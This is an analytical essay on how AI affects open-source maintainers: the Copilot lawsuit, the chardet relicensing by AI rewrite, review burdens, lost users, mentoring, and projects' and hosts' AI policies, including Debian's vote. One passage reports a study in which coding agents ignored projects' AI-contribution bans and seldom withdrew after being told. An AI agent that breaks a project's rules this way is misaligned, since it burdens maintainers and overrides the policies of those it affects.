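Many open-source maintainers earn nothing from their projects and have no employer to bargain with over AI tools. They object that AI companies trained models on their code without asking, and that AI makes it easy to rewrite a program and drop its licence. They also say that people send them more AI-written changes than they can check, and that AI is driving away the users and newcomers who keep projects going.

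### Training on public code

Attribution is one of the most common conditions in open-source licences. Anyone who passes on a copy of the code, or something derived from it, must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice, as the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) explains.

GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot on billions of lines of public code, but its suggestions came without the original programmers' names or licences. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued both companies and Microsoft. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their own code almost word for word. In May 2023 a district judge dismissed most of the original claims, including those for fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further amendments, two claims for breach of contract remained, along with one under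 a section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that makes it illegal to remove copyright information, such as the author's name, from a work.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of that last claim. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore sue. But they held that Copilot removes nothing from an existing copy, because it creates a new work that never contained the information. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped out the information before training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not made clear in time that they were pursuing it.

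The district court still has to decide whether the companies honoured the licences, according to Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). But none of the three claims was for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case is unlikely to settle whether training on public code infringes copyright. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, said in the same article that it was "very easy to overread this decision" and pointed out that the court left open whether the generated code infringes.

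The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sided against the plaintiffs and called the ruling a big win for programmers and internet users. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) explains that the group opposed turning a narrow rule into a new source of liability. A broad reading of the rule could also have threatened people who write something similar to existing code without crediting anyone.

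Another appeals court has been less favourable to AI developers. The Third Circuit held that fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, did not protect Ross Intelligence when it trained a legal research tool on Westlaw's case summaries. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so the ruling's relevance to coding tools is uncertain.

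Defenders of training can reply that programmers have always learned by reading each other's code, without being expected to credit every project they learned from. Most of what a model writes draws on patterns common to thousands of projects, so it has no particular author to credit. This is a good answer for ordinary output but not for near-verbatim copies, which do have an author. It also doesn't address consent. Sandler told Learner, in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, that people wrote much of this software partly for ideological reasons, and that companies can now work it into proprietary products. Someone who published code to keep software free has a reasonable complaint about that, even if the law allows it.

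### The chardet rewrite

Copyleft licences require a modified program to stay under its original terms, but they don't cover a new program that does the same job. In March 2026 two programmers disagreed about whether an AI had produced a modified program or a new one.

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence for libraries. Dan Blanchard has been its main maintainer since 2013 and has made nearly 700 commits, against 48 by the next most active contributor, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, which comes with the language, but the LGPL ruled that out. In 2021 he wrote that he would change the licence if he could.

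On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. The chardet changelog now lists the licence as 0BSD, which does not even require credit. According to the changelog, the rewrite also improved accuracy, correctly identifying the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than the previous version.

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. He said it was irrelevant to call it a complete rewrite, because they had ample exposure to the original code. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). He contrasted their method with a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what a program does and another team that has never seen its code writes a new program from the description.

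Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to show that new code is independent. He said he had started in an empty folder without the old code, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and reviewed every part of the result. A plagiarism detector found an average similarity of 0.04% between the old and new versions.

That figure doesn't settle the matter, because translating chardet into another programming language would also produce low similarity. Most people would still consider the translation a derived work, Corbet notes. Claude had almost certainly seen chardet during training, and Simon Willison found that it had also read some of the old code during the rewrite. But exposure alone doesn't prove copying. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version of chardet to stay under it. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said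 that as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. Unless someone does, Blanchard seems to have the better legal argument.

ShiftMag argues that Blanchard's mistake was to keep chardet's name and its place in Python's package library. If he had released his version under a new name, users could have chosen between the two. But people who updated chardet received different code under a different licence.

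The case matters beyond chardet because copyleft has always relied partly on the cost of rewriting. A company that disliked a library's terms could pay programmers to write a replacement, but accepting the terms was usually cheaper. If an agent can write the replacement in a few days, companies no longer have to accept many libraries' terms. Companies' own software could be rewritten this way too, although that is harder without seeing the code. Pilgrim could go to court, but Corbet expects that to be expensive and the outcome uncertain.

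### Cheap changes and expensive checking

People used to have to learn something about how an open-source program worked before they could change it, and that effort limited how many changes they sent. An AI agent can now produce a plausible change in minutes. The maintainer still has to decide whether the project needs it, whether it does what the sender says, and what else it might break. This takes longer than before if the sender can't explain the code.

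Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told Learner that language models also tend to alter parts of a file unrelated to the problem, which gives reviewers more to read. He thinks many people who submit these changes just want to put "Python contributor" on their CVs. People did something similar before, running a spellchecker over a project's documentation and submitting the result. But a reviewer could check those corrections at a glance, whereas checking a plausible change to the code may take hours.

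Even experts can burden reviewers with AI-generated code. A member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, submitted a pull request of 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that more than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions to the project. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, a change that size takes about 63 hours to review, and most projects want more than one reviewer for anything important. But a limit on the size of pull requests would have dealt with that burden, so some of the developers who asked for a ban probably had other objections as well.

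curl shows what happens when senders can also earn money. More than 20 billion devices and programs have had its main component installed, by its maintainers' estimate, but Daniel Stenberg has long been the only person working on it full time. curl used to pay outsiders who found security flaws, up to $4,660 for a single report. In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of these payments because of an "explosion of AI slop reports", which he said took a serious mental toll as well as time. He put AI slop at 20% of curl's security reports in 2025, according to Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*.

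Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1 in 200 chance of earning $500. It brings in $2.50 on average, so sending as many as possible is profitable, while maintainers have to disprove 199 false reports for every real one. Ending the payments removes this incentive, but honest researchers lose their reward too.

Maintainers also find real bugs with AI. Stenberg told Learner that the tools are "much better at finding the problems" than at fixing them. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) quotes a maintainer who strongly disagreed with a statement in favour of AI tools in open source but still used Copilot to review larger changes. This maintainer said it was much better than people at catching security problems and subtle bugs. Another found that it caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that took knowledge of the subject to spot.

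AI has made some checking easier, but not checks that require knowing what the project is for. Real bug reports can also add to the backlog. If AI finds flaws faster than it can fix them, volunteers have to fix the rest, and a real security flaw is harder to ignore than a false report.

Few studies measure how much more reviewing maintainers now do. Geerling, in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, reports more poor AI-written pull requests across the more than 300 projects he manages, but gives no count. The best figures cover public AI projects at 224 organisations, many of which pay their programmers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, while human review comments per thousand lines fell by about half. If both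 changes happened in one project, its reviewers would write about 40% more comments in total. The figures may differ for volunteer projects, where reviewers have even less time to spare.

### A model of lost users

AI could also harm open source even if maintainers receive no AI-generated submissions. Koren and colleagues built an economic model in which AI agents choose and install packages, the open-source code that other programs build on.

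In the model, a developer first builds a package without knowing how good it will turn out. The developer then decides whether to share it, which means documenting and maintaining it. Sharing is worthwhile only if the reward outweighs that extra work. The reward comes from users who visit the project, and can be reputation, job offers, consulting work or sales of paid extras. Someone who uses the package through an agent benefits from the code but never visits the project, so the developer gets nothing.

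If a share *v* of use goes through agents, the reward per user falls by the same share. Agents also make packages easier to use, which multiplies their usefulness by (1 − *v*)^(−1/*θ*), where *θ* measures how readily people switch between using packages directly and through an agent. Because new software builds on old, this also lowers the cost of development. With *v* at 70% and *θ* at 3, packages become 49% more useful and the cost of developing a new one falls by 12%. That saving would offset an 11% fall in the reward per user, but the reward falls by 70%.

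The table uses the model's formulas, with *v* set to 70% and Koren and colleagues' preferred values for everything else. In the middle column, developers build packages with agents, but users still visit the projects. In the last column, users have also switched to agents.

| Change from a world without agents | Only developers use agents | Users also use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Packages developed | +16% | −74% |
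| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The benefit to users in the last column is the product of ease of use, quality and variety, or 1.49 × 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.64. Losing 70% of the packages cuts the variety term by only 55% because people can often use another package instead.

The steep fall depends partly on the assumption that all the reward comes from direct users. Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time, and a company that maintains a package for its own products doesn't need anyone to visit the documentation. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this, but calculate that if users of agents contributed nothing, at least 84% of revenue would have to come from sources like these to keep development at its old level. They think many projects are far from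 that. They suggest that AI companies pay maintainers according to use, as Spotify pays musicians.

The other assumption is that agents don't reduce the cost of sharing and maintaining a package. In the model, the number of shared packages depends on the reward per user divided by that cost. If agents cut the cost by 70% too, the number would not fall. Maintainers' complaints about review suggest that agents have not yet reduced the cost, but they could.

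Some parameter values are also rough. Nobody had estimated how easily people swap one open-source package for another, so Koren and colleagues borrowed a figure from research on video games.

### What the data show about lost users

Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, is one example. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator said in early 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80%. This is what the model predicts, although it is one company's account and other things may have hurt its sales. Learner reports that in a later experiment with six coding models, Koren's team found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers.

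Programmers also ask each other far fewer questions in public. Stack Overflow received more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT's release and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026. The decline supports the idea that AI replaces contact between people, but it doesn't show that maintainers have lost income or stopped sharing their work.

There is no sign yet of the predicted fall in new packages. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found no obvious change in the rate at which people create Python packages, while Malo and colleagues found faster growth. The model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* predicts a fall only in the long run, after users have switched to agents, so these figures don't refute it. But they don't support the title's claim that vibe coding is already killing open source.

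Evidence on participation is mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that after projects adopted AI tools, their average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, though the typical project still had one. People opened fewer issues (public bug reports and feature requests), and those issues took longer to resolve. Fewer issues could mean that users have stopped talking to maintainers, as the model assumes, or that developers now fix problems without reporting them first.

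### Newcomers in Google Summer of Code

Maintainers need some newcomers to become maintainers themselves. Google Summer of Code has encouraged this since 2005 by paying newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects with mentors from those projects. Xing and colleagues searched the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 discussions about generative AI, all from March 2025 onwards. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, choosing people with a wide range of opinions about AI.

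Mentors said applications and starter tasks no longer showed what a newcomer could do. Some proposals still contained the chatbot's introductory line. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then discovered the person could not use Git, the basic tool for saving and sharing changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. A newcomer told the same mentor that they couldn't submit more work until their AI allowance renewed.

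Mentors responded with interviews, extra tests and closer review. One mentor estimated that reviewing work took perhaps 20–30% longer when the contributor had disclosed using AI. Much of this time would otherwise have gone into teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not handle the extra work.

AI helped some mentors. One used it to prepare introductory material, and another said that AI summaries let them manage a workload that would have been a struggle three or four years earlier. A newcomer can also get immediate feedback from a tool instead of waiting for a volunteer in another time zone.

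The study is good evidence of what mentors now have to do, but much weaker evidence of what newcomers learn. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, and people with problems are more likely to post on a mailing list. They also didn't measure whether fewer participants stay with their projects or return as mentors. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme and sells AI tools, though the findings are hardly favourable to either.

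### Which complaints are about labour

Labour disputes usually concern pay, hours and job security. The complaint about review fits this description best, because it is about hours. For people with paid positions, such as Stenberg, extra review is a heavier workload. Volunteers can refuse it without risking a wage, but many feel responsible for software that others depend on, so they do this dull work unpaid.

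Losing attention matters to maintainers partly because it can reduce their income. Tailwind's falling revenue is an obvious example, but unpaid work can also lead to a job. A few months before interviewing at the Financial Times, Learner released a free tool that traces the paths of rivers, and credits it with leading to a job there. If employers stop trusting contributions as evidence of skill, beginners lose one way into a profession that is already hiring fewer of them. The shortage of junior jobs may also be worsening the review problem by giving more people a reason to pad their CVs with AI-written changes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

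The objections to training and relicensing are more like an author's dispute over royalties. The programmers had already done the work and chosen not to charge for it. They asked others to credit them or to share any improvements, and AI makes both terms easier to avoid. Losing credit can still cost them money, since credit helps people find work. But in the chardet dispute, a volunteer used AI to escape another volunteer's terms, so employers and AI companies don't always gain when a maintainer loses.

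Nobody can lay off unpaid maintainers, but they have no wages to negotiate and no contract that could include a clause about AI. They can restrict which contributions they accept or stop maintaining the project, but stopping would hurt its users well before it hurt the companies that sell coding tools.

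## Projects and hosting sites that restrict AI-written code

Most open-source projects with written rules about AI-generated code accept it on conditions, and a minority discourage or ban it. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found 118 with such rules. Of these, 51% welcomed AI help, 27% permitted it and 22% discouraged it. The last group, 26 projects or under 3% of the 1,000, includes both outright bans and milder rules, such as the social network Mastodon's statement that it generally does not encourage AI-assisted contributions.

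### How common restrictions are

A larger count by the same researchers and a colleague found even less restriction. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, 245 from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 from well-known projects and organisations that they added by hand. About 83% allowed AI-written code and 15% forbade it. They see no early sign of a move towards restriction. The two counts are hard to compare, though, because the first put discouragement and bans together, while the second has a category only for bans. The second also searched the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, and such projects probably don't mind people using agents.

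Two other collections show a similar balance, though neither is a random sample. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang and colleagues sorted 67 prominent projects by their main approach. Fourteen aimed to keep AI-generated work out entirely, 40 accepted it under special conditions, and 13 applied their ordinary quality rules. Among the 40 projects with special conditions, 43% still refused some kinds of AI input, such as pull requests written entirely by a model.

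The analyst firm RedMonk collected the policies of 86 organisations, some suggested by readers, for *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026). Most of those with a formal policy permit AI. RedMonk found that bans first clustered in low-level software such as operating systems, where reviewers are scarcest, and later spread to desktop programs, such as the image editor GIMP, and game engines.

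Counts based on GitHub miss projects that have left it, and some left partly because of AI. The programming language Zig moved to Codeberg and said it looked forward to fewer violations of its AI ban there, because GitHub had been pushing users to write bug reports with Copilot. Kordex's *Moving to Codeberg* gives GitHub's growing focus on AI as a reason for moving Kord Extensions, which had banned AI contributions since 2023. But departures are unlikely to have reversed the overall result, since Hora and Robbes's count would need another 66 restrictive projects for the two sides to be level.

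### Gentoo, Zig and Godot

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, which means that its volunteers assemble an operating system from other people's software. Its council voted unanimously in April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, according to Górny (2024), in *AI policy approved*. (Debian, another distribution, rejected a ban.)

Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024), one of the earliest bans, gives reasons of copyright, quality and ethics. AI output might infringe someone's copyright, and it might also weaken Gentoo's own. Copyleft depends on copyright, so if nobody holds copyright in a piece of generated code, Gentoo can't require others to share their changes to it. On quality, the council thought it unfair to make people search plausible text for a model's mistakes. The ethical reasons include energy use, spam and "significant harm to employees", so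 the ban was partly a protest on behalf of workers.

Gentoo still distributes programs whose own developers use AI. Such programs would be hard to avoid, since even the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code. The council said it might reconsider its policy for a tool that raised none of its three concerns, so better code alone would not be enough.

Zig's *Code of Conduct* bars contributors from using language models to write code or prose, correct spelling, translate or find bugs. Contributors also may not share ideas that came from brainstorming with a chatbot, even in their own words. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate it.

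In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026), who works for the foundation that runs Zig, treats the time spent on a newcomer's first pull request as a bet that the person will stay and become valuable. For Cro, this matters more than the quality of the code. Zig already receives more pull requests than its team can review. Cro says most of the AI-assisted ones it received were poor, and thinks it irrational to bet on their senders when so many other people want to contribute.

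Suppose helping a newcomer takes a maintainer five hours longer than writing the change alone, and one newcomer in ten stays and later does 200 hours of useful work. That is an average of 20 hours of work per newcomer helped, so the help is worthwhile. If only one AI user in fifty stays, the average is four hours and the maintainer loses time, even if the first change was good.

Cro gives no figures for how many AI users stay. The argument also depends on a surplus of willing newcomers, which many small projects lack. And some people in the Trio trial learned well with AI, so Zig's rule probably turns away some promising contributors.

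The ban may also keep some useful code out of Zig. The developers of Bun, a JavaScript tool written in Zig and owned by Anthropic, changed their copy of Zig's compiler so that Bun compiled four times as fast. According to Willison (2026), they said the ban was why they did not plan to offer the change to Zig. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have turned down the patch anyway because it had consequences for the language itself.

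Godot, an open-source game engine, used to discourage AI use but prohibit only contributions made entirely by AI, according to its *Pull request rules and guidelines*. In June 2026 it announced a stricter policy, under which contributors must write all substantial code themselves and may use AI only for "menial things" such as completing a line or finding and replacing text (Godot, 2026). They must disclose even this use, and they may not use AI to write messages to maintainers. Unlike Zig, Godot allows machine translation of text a person wrote.

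Godot's reasons resemble Cro's. Reviewing is tedious, and volunteers put up with it partly because they are teaching someone who may later share the work. They lose that reason when a contributor passes their feedback to a model instead of learning from it. Godot also decided to require people with three or fewer accepted pull requests to get permission before adding features or making major changes to existing code. The rule will slow some capable newcomers who never use AI, but maintainers can enforce it without guessing whether AI wrote the code.

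### Codeberg and SourceHut

The time spent reviewing AI-written code is a weaker reason for a hosting site to ban it than for a project. Nobody at the site has to review the programs it stores, so an AI-written program with no other contributors takes up no maintainer's time. Codeberg and SourceHut therefore gave other reasons as well.

Codeberg is a German non-profit association whose active members vote on its policies. About half of them voted in July 2026, and roughly a third of all active members supported the restriction. SourceHut's staff made their own decision a month later, which took effect for new projects on 10 September.

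| | Codeberg | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Members, by 358 votes to 144 with 14 abstentions | Staff, after a discussion with users |
| What the new terms bar | Projects that consist mostly of AI-written code | Original work made with generative AI, and software that helps people use it |
| Main exceptions | Projects with an active community or a substantial history before AI, and maintainers who accepted AI-written changes from others | Copies of outside projects such as Linux, and private use of AI to review code or look for security flaws |
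| Further leeway | Staff will probably tolerate small experiments and personal scripts | Staff will consider exceptions case by case |
| Existing projects | No mass deletion | May stay if they stop using AI, with no fixed deadline for others to leave |

Much of Codeberg's explanation is about money. AI companies' crawlers load every page of the site, including endless filtered lists of bug reports, when they could download the code instead. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700, an increase it blames on demand from AI. It also describes AI-built projects with one developer and almost no users that use as many resources as some of its largest community projects.

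The ban can help only with the last of these problems, the waste of resources. It won't stop the crawlers or lower the price of drives. A limit on each project's storage and automatic testing would deal with the waste more directly, and it would apply equally to people who waste resources without AI.

Codeberg also worries about collaboration, which a limit on storage would not address. Someone who needed a small tool used to look for an existing one and perhaps improve it. Now they can generate their own, publish it and never look at it again. If enough people do this, those who still work on shared programs find fewer partners and get less out of it, so more of them give up. Codeberg offers this as its own observation and gives no figures. It also says trust is suffering because users have accused people of using AI when they had written everything themselves.

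SourceHut also mentions servers and hardware, but says its reasons are mainly political and ethical, with the climate first. It objects that companies trained their models on open-source code without regard for the licences, and cites the chardet rewrite as a way round copyleft. It concedes that the tools find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them.

In its statement, SourceHut also makes two of the charges that critics bring on behalf of paid programmers. It says AI is "disrupting labor", and that companies pay people in poor countries very little to help train models that then undercut workers in rich ones. The payroll and Copilot studies give some support to the claim about disruption, at least for beginners. SourceHut also says researchers have linked AI to "deskilling". The experiments support that for learners who let a tool do the work, but not yet for experienced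 programmers.

A hosting rule can do little about either problem, since SourceHut has no control over how many juniors employers hire. SourceHut calls the rule a small contribution, meant to state its position and give people who share these concerns a place to work.

### Whether a host should be neutral

Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, objected in *Codeberg Divides* the day after Codeberg explained its vote. He wants GitHub to have stronger competitors, and would especially like some of them to be associations. But he needs a host to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software it stores, and doesn't need it to be democratic. A majority of members can decide at any time that certain projects no longer belong.

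He also thought the rule was badly written. In his view, if Codeberg wants no AI at all, it should say so, and if it objects to spam and waste, it should write rules against those. Ronacher expects moderate users to leave. He believes open-source programmers can use language models to take power from large corporations, so excluding the models' users would weaken Codeberg's cause.

Neither site has answered him by name. SourceHut comes closest, saying in its statement that every organisation has politics and that SourceHut is open about its own. Codeberg says it exists for people who improve software together and would rather not spend donations on abandoned programs. On power, SourceHut points out that private companies own the models and give little back.

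A small association that runs a hosting site can reasonably choose what to support rather than stay neutral, particularly when people who disagree can move to GitHub or run the same hosting software on their own server. A ban on AI-written code at GitHub would be harder to defend, because it would shut people out of much of open source.

Ronacher's argument about predictability is more convincing. Codeberg's existing users had built their projects under different terms, and many of them can learn from its "early, but informal guidelines" only that they are unlikely to have trouble. SourceHut's rule, published a month after his essay, is close to the clear line he asked for, although he would presumably dislike where SourceHut drew it.

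### Enforcing the rules

Borisov points out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that Codeberg has not explained how it will decide whether AI wrote most of a project. A developer might design a program, have an agent write 80% of the lines and then rewrite half of those by hand. AI would have written 80% of the first draft but 40% of the final code, so whether it wrote most of the program depends on which version Codeberg counts. Ronacher says he could not assign percentages to his own recent projects.

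Software can't reliably identify AI-written code either. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a program that scored 97.2% on a standard measure of accuracy when identifying which of five agents had produced each of 33,580 pull requests. But telling five agents apart is a different task from telling an agent from a person. The researchers had not yet tested their method on pull requests that people submit with an agent's code inside, which are the ones a ban most needs to catch. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million projects, found substantial agent activity that earlier surveys of pull requests and configuration files had missed.

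Even a good detector of AI-written code would flag some code that people wrote themselves. A detector might catch 95% of AI-written pull requests and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If a fifth of all pull requests were AI-written, then out of every 100 it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag four. About one accusation in six would be false, and a volunteer who is falsely accused after spending a weekend on a fix may stop contributing.

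Coding agents rarely check for a ban. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents real bugs to fix in copies of 49 projects that had rules about AI. Without prompting, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 3.5% of runs, and none declined to work on a project that bans AI. When the researchers copied the ban into the agents' instructions, one agent refused in three of 30 runs and the other three never refused. When the researchers told agents afterwards that they had broken the rule and asked them to fix their submissions, even the most responsive agent withdrew in only 23% of cases.

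The agents were following a user's request, and developers may not want an agent to overrule its user because of a file it finds in a project. Newer models may behave differently. But the results mean someone who relies on an agent and never reads the rules can break a ban without knowing it.

Enforcement therefore depends mostly on honesty. SourceHut won't use detection software or search for hidden AI use, but it will suspend people it discovers lying. Codeberg won't scan its projects systematically. Cro says that some people who sent code to Zig claimed they had not used AI, then revealed that they had by passing on a model's mistaken answers to reviewers' questions. Reviewers can catch people this way only when the model is wrong, and only after spending time on the conversation.

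Cro thinks Zig's ban is a choice about whom to invest in, so it doesn't need to catch every line of AI-written code, and people who call it unenforceable have misunderstood it. A ban can also be useful without perfect enforcement, because honest people will follow it and maintainers can close obvious violations without debating their merits. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against poor AI-written work in project policies. The most common were closing pull requests aggressively (48%) and banning users (21%), both of which usually rely on a maintainer's judgement of the submission.

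Some controls apply whether or not AI wrote the code. In 2026 GitHub began letting projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, and it later added limits on how many an outsider can send, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026). These controls work against every kind of unwanted submission, but they also shut out honest beginners. The article raises the question of whether a project's community can still renew itself once it stops depending on outside contributions.

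### Whether restrictions have worked

There is little evidence on whether bans reduce unwanted submissions, and Godot's experience is discouraging. In April 2026 a Godot contributor wrote that pull requests made entirely by AI had increased even though the rules prohibited them (StarryWorm (2026), in *Add self-disclosure for AI bots*). The project responded by adding text designed to make AI agents identify themselves. Two months later Godot still reported a rise, despite automatically banning people who submitted such work.

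The increase doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, because submissions might have grown faster without it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) found that pull requests also rose across 294 projects after they adopted AI. Zig hoped that leaving GitHub would reduce violations, but Cro's essay gives no figures from before and after the move.

There is just as little evidence that bans drive people away. Sudhanshu K (2026) reports in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* that the developers of the Helium browser removed the copies of their code from Codeberg in August 2026. Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects, so the AI rule may not have been the only reason. Restrictions can also attract people. Kord Extensions, for example, had moved to Codeberg to get away from AI tools.

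Godot probably has little accepted work to lose by restricting AI-written code. Over two release cycles, only 47 of the roughly 3,700 pull requests it accepted (about 1.3%) disclosed any use of AI, according to Santra (2026), and some of those were a maintainer's own experiments. The count leaves out contributors who hid their use of AI and people who read the rules and decided not to contribute.

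Researchers could study the effects of bans by comparing projects that introduced one with similar projects that didn't, counting rejected pull requests, hours of review and newcomers who returned. They would have to account for rules that keep changing. Hora and colleagues followed 92 dedicated AI policy files, nearly all created in 2026, and maintainers had revised half of them by September.

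## Projects that allow AI-written code

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about AI, ranging from a ban to no special restrictions, and chose the most permissive. Debian is a Linux distribution that volunteers have built since 1993, and several other distributions, including Ubuntu, are based on it. Like most projects with written rules on AI, it now allows AI-written code. But the full rankings in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) show that its developers were far from agreement.

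### Debian's vote

In February 2026, Lucas Nussbaum, a former Debian project leader, sent Debian's voting mailing list a draft resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions. One critic replied that the draft played down the ethics of using AI. The critic thought AI companies were behaving unethically and trying to make everyone complicit, and wanted Debian to urge other projects to reject their tools too. The discussion ended without a vote. When the question came back in July, eight people each proposed a text.

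Debian's developers rank the proposals and "none of the above" in order of preference. For each pair of options, the project counts how many voters preferred each one, and it drops any proposal that fails to beat "none of the above". A remaining proposal wins if it beats all the others.

Debian has 1,045 developers, and 425 of them voted, according to Debian's tally sheet (2026). Voters could rank two options equally, so each pair of counts in the table adds up to fewer than 425.

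| Proposal | Approach | Result against "none of the above" | Result against the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM contributions to Debian | Ban | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Debian is created by humans | Ban on AI output | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | Discourage, with some binding rules | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| A cautious approach to generative AI | Discourage | 276–133 | 130–210 |
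| Avoid the use of LLM (climate) | Discourage | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | Allow with conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | Allow with conditions | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible Use of Generative AI | Allow under ordinary rules | 281–126 | Winner |

Matthias Geiger proposed the full ban, which would have become part of the Social Contract, Debian's founding promise to its users. Changing that document requires a three-to-one majority, but the ban didn't get even a simple majority. Gard Spreemann's proposal, "Debian is created by humans", would have barred AI-generated content from direct contributions, including bug reports and emails, while letting contributors use AI to research or criticise their work.

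Three other proposals would have discouraged AI. Ian Jackson's, the strictest, asked everyone to avoid language models, required people to write their own messages and disclose any use of AI, and threatened disciplinary action against those who didn't. Tobias Frost's and Holger Levsen's proposals would only have encouraged developers to avoid AI where practical. Levsen objected mainly on climate grounds, and his text condemned the use of language models but not the people who use them.

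Nussbaum and Pierre-Elliott Bécue each proposed allowing AI under certain conditions. Contributors would have to understand what they submitted, take responsibility for it and not share confidential information with outside AI services. They should also say when AI had done a significant part of the work. Bécue thought a ban would be counterproductive and impossible to enforce.

Marc Haber's winning proposal keeps most of these conditions but only encourages disclosure. AI-assisted work has to meet the same standards as any other, and anyone planning a large automated change must discuss it first, as they would without AI. Nussbaum's version came closest to beating it. One of the main differences was whether contributors had to disclose their use of AI, so disclosure probably divided the voters who were willing to allow AI.

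### How divided Debian is

Debian's winning proposal beat Spreemann's full ban on AI output by 287 votes to 115. But voters also preferred the ban to "none of the above" by 21 votes, so it would have passed if those had been the only two options and everyone had kept the same preferences. Debian would then be the best-known project to forbid AI-written contributions.

The two results are compatible because many developers could accept either policy. Of the 425 people who voted, 281 preferred Haber's proposal to "none of the above" and 213 preferred Spreemann's, so at least 69 must have ranked both above "none of the above". Some probably wanted any clear rule after months of argument. Sponsors showed a similar willingness to consider several options. Russ Allbery, for example, sponsored Spreemann's ban, Frost's cautious approach and one of the proposals to allow AI with conditions, though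 a sponsor may just want voters to have the choice.

Opponents of AI are still a large minority. About a third of voters preferred Spreemann's ban to the policy that won, and about a third preferred even the full ban to "none of the above". Levsen's climate statement beat "none of the above", so a majority supported a criticism of AI that the winning text leaves out. Nussbaum, who had sponsored the winning text as well as writing his own, said afterwards that he regretted that it did not acknowledge the legitimate concerns about AI, including its environmental impact and the strain that scraping puts on the open web.

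Some people also found the vote uncomfortable. Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, called it a hard decision and was glad the ballot was secret.

### Volunteers' time and programmers' jobs

None of the eight proposals treats the loss of programmers' jobs as a separate ground. Their main grounds are copyright, quality, community, scraping and the climate. Nussbaum comes closest, listing AI's impact on the IT industry among people's concerns. Jackson objects to the "exploitation of authors", but his complaint is about consent and applies equally to authors who still have work. SourceHut and Gentoo, by contrast, gave harm to workers as one of their reasons for restricting AI.

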